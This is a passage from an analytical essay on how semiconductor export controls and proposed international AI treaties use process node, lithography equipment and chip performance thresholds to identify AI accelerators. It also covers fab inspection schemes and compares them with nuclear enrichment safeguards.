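A phone chip falls well under the limit on N6 or N5. At 3 nm, a rough estimate puts a chip of the same size over the limit, but a count from the design file would probably put it under, because no real chip uses the full density of its process everywhere. This problem will get worse as processes become denser, which may be why the limit for packages without HBM rises over time. The result also depends on how density is defined, which the rule doesn't specify. Huawei's way of counting gives figures about a third higher than those in the table.

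The laptop chip is far over the limit, and would still be over the 2029 limit for chips without HBM. The foundry therefore has to rely on the designer's statement about the chip. Apple, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Nvidia are all on the Bureau's list of 33 approved designers. If Apple states that a laptop chip has a TPP below 4,800 and isn't meant for data centres, the foundry can accept that. A designer without approved or authorised status would not have this option for the same chip.

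Nvidia's approved status doesn't exempt the H100, because an accurate datasheet lists a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824, which is above the control threshold. But a licence exception lets foundries ship an approved designer's accelerators to private companies outside the restricted countries for further production or storage, so TSMC can send finished wafers to a packaging plant.

An accelerator made on an old node can pass the transistor test by having fewer than 30 billion transistors. Groq's first chip has an area of 725 square millimetres, so it would need a density of 41 million transistors per square millimetre to reach that number. TSMC's N7 reaches 91 million. If density halves with each of the two generations back from N7, a 14 nm process would reach about 23 million, or 17 billion transistors for the whole chip. The chip's TPP of 6,000 puts it in the upper tier, but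 a foundry that relied on the transistor count wouldn't have to presume that it belongs there.

The rule therefore uses node only to select the chips a foundry has to ask about, then uses transistor count and the designer's reputation to identify which of them are accelerators. Without the second and third steps, the Bureau would have required licences for most of TSMC's output. Wrongly catching a chip also does less harm under this rule than under a production cap, because the foundry can usually still make the chip after a statement or form is provided.

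The rule is still in force. The Trump administration has kept and amended it, though it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of chip controls from the same week. Designers based in Taiwan and some other countries count as authorised if they have no parent company in a restricted country and agree to let the foundry report on them. That status was due to narrow in April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, a company will be authorised only if it has applied for approved status, and then only for 180 days. The Bureau expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers.

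Foundries must also report to the Bureau every quarter on the controlled chips they make for authorised designers, including product names and quantities sold. So the largest foundries already have a system for telling a government how many such chips they have made for particular customers, although it does not cover approved designers like Nvidia.

A newer rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), changed how the bureau reviews licences for certain chips going to China. One condition uses node to define the foundry capacity it protects. Making the chips for China must not divert capacity that would otherwise produce chips on a similar or more advanced node for US users. Another condition limits shipments to China and Macau to half of what the company ships to US customers.

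### Limits on lithography machines

The US rules put lithography machines into three groups. The first is machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes EUV. The second is machines that use 193 nm light, can resolve features of 45 nm or less, and have an overlay error of at most 1.50 nm. The third has the same wavelength and resolution but an overlay error between 1.50 and 2.40 nm. Overlay error here means the misalignment between two layers printed by the same machine.

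The resolution test is really a test for immersion. The rule uses the Rayleigh formula with k1 at its floor of 0.25, so to reach 45 nm a machine needs a numerical aperture of at least

0.25 × 193 / 45 ≈ 1.07.

A lens working in air can't have an aperture above 1, so no dry machine meets the test. An immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35 comes out at 36 nm and easily meets it. The controls therefore distinguish among immersion machines only by overlay.

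The first two groups need a licence for any destination in China. For the third, the restrictions depend mainly on who the buyer is and what the fab makes, so a Chinese fab that makes only 28 nm chips can often still buy one of these machines. The overlay limits make some physical sense. If a fab aligns two masks separately to the same earlier layer, each with an error of 2.4 nm, the masks would typically miss each other by √2 × 2.4 ≈ 3.4 nm, just within the 3.5 nm that ASML worked to for 7 nm nodes. With an error of 1.6 nm, slightly above the country-wide control's limit of 1.50 nm, the masks would miss each other by about 2.3 nm, which meets even the 2.4 nm that ASML required for 5 nm nodes. These are best cases, because real fabs have other sources of error, but they suggest that the country-wide control doesn't cover some machines that can do 7 nm-class work.

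The Bureau of Industry and Security has tried to close this gap by controlling upgrades to the machine and related software. The January 2025 rule covers parts and software that would improve an immersion machine's resolution and bring its overlay within the limits, and anything that raises its output by more than 1 percent. It also covers chip-design software for multipatterning and software that optimises DUV masks. The Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) had already extended US jurisdiction to some equipment made abroad.

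ASML is Dutch, however, so the Dutch government decides on most of these sales. It has blocked EUV exports to China since 2019, according to the American Enterprise Institute. It restricted DUV sales later, in stages. Asia Times reports that by January 2024 it had revoked licences for two of ASML's best immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, leaving the older NXT:1980 series as possibly the best that Chinese fabs could buy. The institute says wider Dutch controls on DUV and measurement equipment came in September 2024, nearly two years after the first US rule, and that Chinese chipmakers stocked up in the meantime. Japan has controlled 23 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, according to TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review*.

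Even the effectiveness of the ban on EUV is now disputed. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told executives at ASML, the only company that sells EUV machines, that Washington believed one could be operating in China. ASML publicly denied this, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), which cites a Bloomberg story. The denial is credible because such a large, complex machine is hard to move and run unnoticed.

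### Why one scanner serves both 28 nm and 7 nm

An immersion machine makes the same kind of exposure whatever the chip. A 28 nm fab needs only one exposure per layer for most of its wiring, while SMIC adds multipatterning for the tighter layers of N+3. To move from 28 nm to a process like N+3, a fab needs new masks, more etching and deposition, and a lot of engineering, but it can keep the same machine. A customer could order a machine in good faith for 28 nm production and use it to make accelerators two years later.

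The American Enterprise Institute gives the example of an immersion machine that was designed for 28 nm chips but that SMIC has been testing for 7 nm. This example supports the technical point better than it supports the policy, because the linked article is about a Chinese-built scanner, which no export licence could have stopped.

### The case for controlling DUV by capability

In *The Lithography Loophole*, the American Enterprise Institute argues that current controls depend too much on which node a buyer declares and which company is buying. Chinese customers accounted for 70 percent of ASML's immersion sales in 2024, by its estimate, and paid $5–7 billion for about 90 machines. It makes three recommendations:

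- The US should control machines by measurable properties such as wavelength, aperture, overlay and immersion, regardless of what the buyer plans to make.
- Regulators should start from a presumption of denial for the whole of China instead of listing individual companies.
- The US and its allies should stop ASML from servicing immersion machines already in China if they are capable of 7nm-class work.

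The first recommendation is a smaller change than it sounds, because the existing rules already use wavelength, resolution and overlay. The second would change more, because a country-wide rule doesn't depend on knowing who owns each company. The Congressional Research Service describes how the company lists fail in practice. In September 2025 the US listed several Chinese firms that it accused of passing controlled equipment to SMIC, but CXMT, which leads China's efforts to make HBM, was still unlisted. Huawei sold its phone brand Honor in 2020, and Honor then resumed business with US suppliers.

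Such a rule would also stop sales to Chinese fabs that make only 28 nm chips for cars and appliances. The institute says its proposal would spare DUV machines that aren't suitable for advanced work even after refurbishment. That exemption may protect dry machines, but it can't protect much 28 nm production if the same immersion scanners can make both 28 nm and advanced chips. Controlling machines by capability misses fewer accelerators but wrongly restricts more of the other chips.

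A servicing ban is probably the most powerful of the three, because China's existing fleet depends on ASML's regular maintenance. The institute worries that without the ban, China could keep its fleet running indefinitely. If China tried to import a machine in pieces, the institute argues, regulators could control key components too, and assembling a scanner from parts would be much harder than buying one.

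If allies refuse, the institute proposes that the US claim jurisdiction over Dutch machines through their American components, such as light sources from Cymer in California. It calls this a last resort and acknowledges that it would cause friction with the Netherlands and probably lead China to retaliate.

### The MATCH Act and the replies

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in 2026, would enact much of this. According to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a summary from the office of Rep. Baumgartner, the House sponsor, the bill would ban sales of immersion machines to anywhere in China "for advanced and legacy chips", which would remove the distinction between nodes for this equipment. It would also restrict exports and servicing for all fabs run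 by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC. A draft text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), sets a policy of denying licences for these exports and services.

The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington imposed its own on their companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The same article reports that an amendment removed a blanket ban on one type of etching machine but kept the core of the bill. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that an administration can change today's controls at will, whereas Congress would have to amend a statute. A line set by statute would therefore last longer but be slower to correct if the technology changed, as it did with the DRAM definition.

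ASML's main reply is that the bill would backfire by speeding up China's development of competing machines. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, made this argument to reporters in October, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, a Chinese state media article citing Reuters. ASML has a strong commercial interest in this argument. It expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from a Dutch technology news site, estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. The argument is still plausible, because a fab that can't buy or maintain ASML's machines has more reason to accept worse Chinese ones. But Aishengna began building immersion machines without the MATCH Act, so the bill could change only the pace of an existing programme.

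The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decision for it. It formally rejected the US MATCH Act in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner also raised serious concerns, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

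The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill, but neither chamber had held a floor vote by August, according to TrendForce. In December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Congress might leave the bill until 2027. ASML can still sell some immersion machines to China and service those already there. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that if the bill passes, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce the law.

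## How proposed production caps would use node and equipment

Treaty proposals mostly use node and equipment to identify which factories to monitor, and seldom to decide which chips to cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Two include caps on chip production, three include fab inspections, and six include tracking of newly made chips. The paper's table marks no proposal as having both caps and fab inspections, although a cap would be hard to enforce without inspectors. However, one of the two proposals with a cap, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, does provide for monitoring at the facilities that make AI chips.

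### What the draft agreement defines

Scher and colleagues define an "advanced" chip as one made on a 28 nm process or finer, and treat AI chips as a subset. Member countries could sell each other non-AI advanced chips, and the machines for making them, without restriction, but would need authorisation to sell either to anyone outside the agreement. The 28 nm threshold would therefore affect exports of the Helio G99 to a non-member, but not how many TSMC could make.

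The draft controls how people use AI chips by regulating clusters. Whatever process node its chips use, a cluster needs monitoring if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power (a TPP of 253,184) or memory (1,280 gigabytes). A cluster of Ascend 950PRs passes the memory limit at 11 chips and the computing limit at 32. Groq's first chip has so little memory that only the computing limit matters, and 43 chips would pass it.

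A production limit can't rely on clusters, because chips are made before they are installed in one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit the "total annual production of AI chips", but it doesn't specify a unit. If the limit counted chips, Huawei could double the computing power it produces under the same limit by replacing the Ascend 950 with the 960. Counting H100-equivalents would avoid this, but the treaty body would still have to decide which chips to count. The draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex.

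Their comments on telling chips apart seem to conflict. They write that no bright line separates AI chips from other chips, but also that phone chips made with the same processes are "easily differentiated". Elsewhere they say a chip's function is difficult to discern from its "outward characteristics".

These statements can all be true if they apply to different chips at different stages. A packaged H100 looks very different from a phone processor, but gaming GPUs and large laptop chips fall somewhere in between. Scher and colleagues suggest looking for large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiply units. However, a wafer in the fab has no HBM attached, Groq's chip has none even when finished, and the Kirin 9030 phone chip also has small matrix units. These features therefore make it easy to tell phone chips from Nvidia's current accelerators after packaging, but they don't help much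 in the fab or with unusual designs.

The draft's production limit is also poorly matched to its purpose, which is to stop a country from building enough manufacturing capacity to make AI chips quickly after leaving the agreement. Limiting AI chip output doesn't limit that capacity, because much of it is in lines that make phone chips. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that 2026's N3 phone wafers could instead make about 2.8 million Rubin GPUs, or roughly 25 million H100-equivalents, if there were enough memory and packaging. That is more than Nvidia's entire output in 2026. For this purpose, a limit on all production at a node makes more sense than it first appears, because it also covers the phone-chip lines.

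A treaty could also update its node line as technology changes. Under the draft, a technical body can propose new definitions, which either the US or China can veto. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of that body can immediately change some limits for thirty days, including those on cluster size and training, but not the definitions that govern chip production. Moving a node line would therefore require both governments to agree, even if SMIC suddenly improved its process.

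### Whether SMIC undermines the case for monitoring

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments can monitor production because so few companies are involved. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic and dominates advanced packaging, three companies make HBM, and only ASML makes EUV machines. If monitoring failed, governments could halt production at these few sites. They also argue that a covert fab couldn't make frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex to build.

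Huawei's supply chain increasingly avoids these companies. SMIC makes its dies without EUV, and CXMT is expanding Chinese production of HBM. Inspectors who watched only the companies on Koopmanschap and Barten's list would miss most of Huawei's output. Scher and colleagues briefly acknowledge that China's emerging domestic supply chain makes some notable AI chips.

A list based on EUV is too short because it omits SMIC. Adding SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and the smaller memory supplier XMC would fill the main gaps and keep the list manageable. SMIC is not a counterexample to the argument about covert fabs, because its existence is publicly known.

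A known fab could also make undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Making the compute dies for 10,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend 950s would take 410 to 790 wafers, depending on yield. Even by Nikkei's low estimate of fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month, that is about a day's output for China's fabs. An occasional visit could easily miss a day's production, so governments would need to monitor SMIC continuously.

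A secret fab without EUV would need few lithography machines, and these would be much easier to hide than a large fleet. At half the American Enterprise Institute's ceiling, one immersion machine could print about 13,800 wafers a year, enough for Ascend 950 dies equivalent to 170,000 to 330,000 H100s.

The rest of the fab's equipment would be harder to hide. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA as leading suppliers of deposition, etching and inspection equipment. A fab needs complete production lines, spare parts and service engineers, so one supplier's machines can't simply replace another's. Multipatterning makes a fab rely more on etching and deposition, which gives inspectors another way to look for fabs that don't use EUV.

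Koopmanschap and Barten expect fab controls to become less effective as AI developers need less computing power to reach dangerous capabilities, because a smaller fab could then make enough chips. But they expect hidden data centres to become a problem sooner, because even a small fab is larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplies.

### What inspectors could do in a fab

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests tracking specialised equipment such as EUV machines to identify "all relevant chip fabrication facilities". This would lead inspectors to TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the memory makers that use EUV, but not to SMIC. Tracking immersion machines as well would lead them to SMIC, but also to many fabs that make nothing more advanced than 28 nm chips.

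*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes using equipment to estimate what a fab can make. EUV machines would indicate which kinds of chips the fab could produce, and its floor area or number of lithography machines would set an upper bound on output. This bound is valid but loose because each machine can print so many chips. The absence of EUV machines is less informative because it rules out a process like TSMC's N5, but not the production of an AI accelerator like the Ascend 950.

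Other measures depend on access to the fab. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews. They rate this as highly feasible and think governments could set it up in less than a year. They rate tracking of materials and equipment, including EUV machines, as medium in feasibility and estimate that it would take one to three years. These estimates assume political will comparable to the US response to 9/11, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, are more cautious, rating the readiness of fab inspections as only medium.

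Barnett and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check that a fab makes no more than a set number of chips, or makes only authorised designs. A list of authorised designs would largely avoid the need to sort chips by node. Designers would submit each product for classification once, and inspectors would match the mask sets in the fab to the list. The treaty body would still need a definition of an AI accelerator, but it could apply the definition to a design file instead of a wafer.

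Harack and colleagues expect TSMC, Nvidia and their governments to resist mutual inspection of leading-edge production, because it could reveal the trade secrets that keep them ahead. They also point out that nobody can image all of a modern chip's transistors without destroying it, or prove that two chips are identical. An inspector therefore can't rule out a hidden change to a few chips.

Enforcing a production cap doesn't require that much certainty. An inspector could cut up one die from a wafer and check its size and whether it consists mostly of identical cores. Random sampling would catch cheating on a large scale. If 5 percent of a fab's wafers held undeclared accelerators, a random sample of 60 wafers would include at least one of them with a probability of

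1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

This only works if the fab can't hide wafers from the sample, so inspectors would also need an accurate count of the wafers that enter and leave.

A complete shutdown would be easier to verify. Barnett and colleagues argue that under a moratorium on new AI computing hardware, rival states could easily check that nobody was making new cutting-edge chips. That is plausible if whole fabs close, because states can tell from satellite images and electricity use whether a fab is running. But closing every fab at 5 nm and below would also stop production of most new high-end phones, while SMIC could keep making Ascends at 7 nm. If the fabs stayed open for phone chips, inspectors would again have to distinguish those chips from accelerators. Scher and colleagues make the same point about a ban on all new AI chips.

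### Five candidate lines

The table applies five possible caps to eight chips. Each node-based cap covers the named node class and anything finer. "Missed" means an accelerator that the cap leaves out, and "caught" means another kind of chip that it covers by mistake. The table covers only the processors, not their memory.

| Chip and process | Any EUV use | 5 nm-class | 7nm-class | 16/14 nm | 28 nm |
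|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, TSMC 5 nm family | Capped | Capped | Capped | Capped | Capped |
| Nvidia A100, TSMC N7 | Missed | Missed | Capped | Capped | Capped |
| Ascend 910B, SMIC N+1 or TSMC 7 nm | Missed | Missed | Capped | Capped | Capped |
| Ascend 950PR, most likely SMIC N+3 | Missed | Missed | Capped | Capped | Capped |
| Groq's first chip, 14 nm | Missed | Missed | Missed | Capped | Capped |
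| Kirin 9030, SMIC N+3 | Uncapped | Uncapped | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Helio G99, TSMC N6 | Caught | Uncapped | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Apple A19, TSMC 3 nm | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| **Missed accelerators** | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| **Wrongly caught chips** | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A cap on chips made with EUV does the worst job of separating AI accelerators from other chips. It misses the same accelerators as a 5 nm cap, and it also covers the chip used in $100 phones. A 5 nm cap defined by transistor density might also start to cover Ascends once Huawei moves to N+4. The one advantage of an EUV cap is that inspectors could check it more easily.

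Moving the cap from 5 nm to 7 nm covers three more accelerators, but it also covers all the phone chips. Moving it to 16/14 nm adds only one more accelerator, Groq's. A 28 nm cap adds no more accelerators in this sample, and it would cover many chips for cars and appliances.

No other node cutoff would separate the five accelerators from the three phone chips. Any cap that covers Groq's 14 nm chip also covers the phone chips, which all use finer processes. A cap that exempts Apple's chip would have to start below 3 nm and would cover none of the accelerators.

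The table counts chip models, not the number of units produced. A cap on EUV chips would miss little of today's production, measured in H100-equivalents, but it would miss more once companies had a reason to avoid EUV.

By contrast, a TPP threshold of 4,800 would sort all eight chips correctly, if inspectors could establish TPP before the chips left the fab. Among the accelerators, the A100 is closest to the threshold, with a TPP of 4,992. A phone chip would have to perform 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second to reach 4,800, more than half the speed of an Ascend 950. Scher and Thiergart also use the US export-control criteria to define AI chips, but warn that the US government has already had to revise those criteria.

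### Capping by node and inspecting by node

A treaty could use process node to decide which chips count towards the cap, or only to decide which fabs inspectors visit. A node threshold that works poorly for the cap can still work well for inspections, because mistakes have different consequences in each case.

A treaty that capped production by node would also cover phone chips. A cap loose enough to allow current phone production would leave room for far more accelerators, and tightening it would restrict phones. The earlier estimates for 2026 are about 3.9 million wafers at 3 and 5 nm, including about 1.6 million for AI. If a treaty froze the total at 3.9 million, companies could move every wafer to AI and make almost two and a half times as many AI chips without breaking the rule, though memory and packaging would limit the increase in practice.

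If such a cap fails to cover an accelerator, companies can legally make that accelerator in unlimited numbers. SMIC could make 3 to 9 million H100-equivalents a year, the range implied by the estimates of its capacity, and inspectors who saw this would have no grounds to object.

If node is used only to choose which fabs to inspect, including a fab that makes phone chips does much less harm than capping its output would. Inspections disrupt the fab's work and could expose its trade secrets, but it can still make as many phone chips as it likes. Leaving out a fab that makes accelerators is more serious, because inspectors would not be there to count them. They might still find the chips later, at a packaging plant or in a data centre. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had a similar problem before the 1990s, when it concentrated on facilities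 that countries had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

Inspections should therefore cover older nodes than a cap would. The 28 nm figure makes sense as the threshold for inspections, because a fab can use the same immersion machines for 28 nm and 7 nm chips. The draft instead calls for monitoring at facilities that are "producing or potentially producing AI chips", and leaves the definition of those facilities to an annex. Under a broad reading of "potentially", a 28 nm fab with immersion machines could still qualify.

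The cost of inspections depends on how many fabs the line includes. Scher and Thiergart put the number needed for AI chip production at fewer than 20, while Barnett and colleagues refer to dozens of highly advanced fabs. A 28 nm line would include more, but they wouldn't all need the same level of inspection. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes stronger checks for more critical chips, with neutral third parties to carry them out. It addresses tampering, but a treaty could apply the same principle to production. The treaty might require permanent monitoring at fabs that make accelerators, and periodic checks at 28 nm fabs for new equipment or unfamiliar mask sets.

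### The 20 percent line for uranium

Nuclear safeguards also rely on a threshold set on a continuous scale. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched at 20 percent or more, but nothing changes abruptly at that point, and the same centrifuges can enrich uranium to levels below or above it.

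The 20 percent line provides little protection by itself, because most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent comes before it. Suppose a plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste. By the standard formula, making a kilogram of 90 percent uranium then takes about 193 units of enrichment work, and about 177 of those, or 92 percent, go into reaching 20 percent.

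Unlike a process node, enrichment is a property of the product. An inspector can measure a sample's uranium-235 content, and the operator can't change the result by renaming the process. Transistor density is measurable too, but it doesn't indicate what a chip is for. The Kirin 9030 and the Ascend 950PR probably have the same density. TPP is a closer equivalent to enrichment, and an inspector could estimate it by running a finished chip, unless the maker had slowed the chip down for the test.

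Connecting many weak chips makes a powerful computer, whereas mixing batches of uranium enriched to 15 percent only makes a larger batch at the same enrichment. A threshold for individual chips therefore also needs a rule for combinations, such as the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster.

In countries without nuclear weapons, IAEA safeguards cover even enrichment plants that make only reactor fuel, so the 20 percent line doesn't determine which plants are inspected. It does affect the IAEA's benchmark for the amount of material from which someone might make a bomb, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kilograms in uranium below the line.
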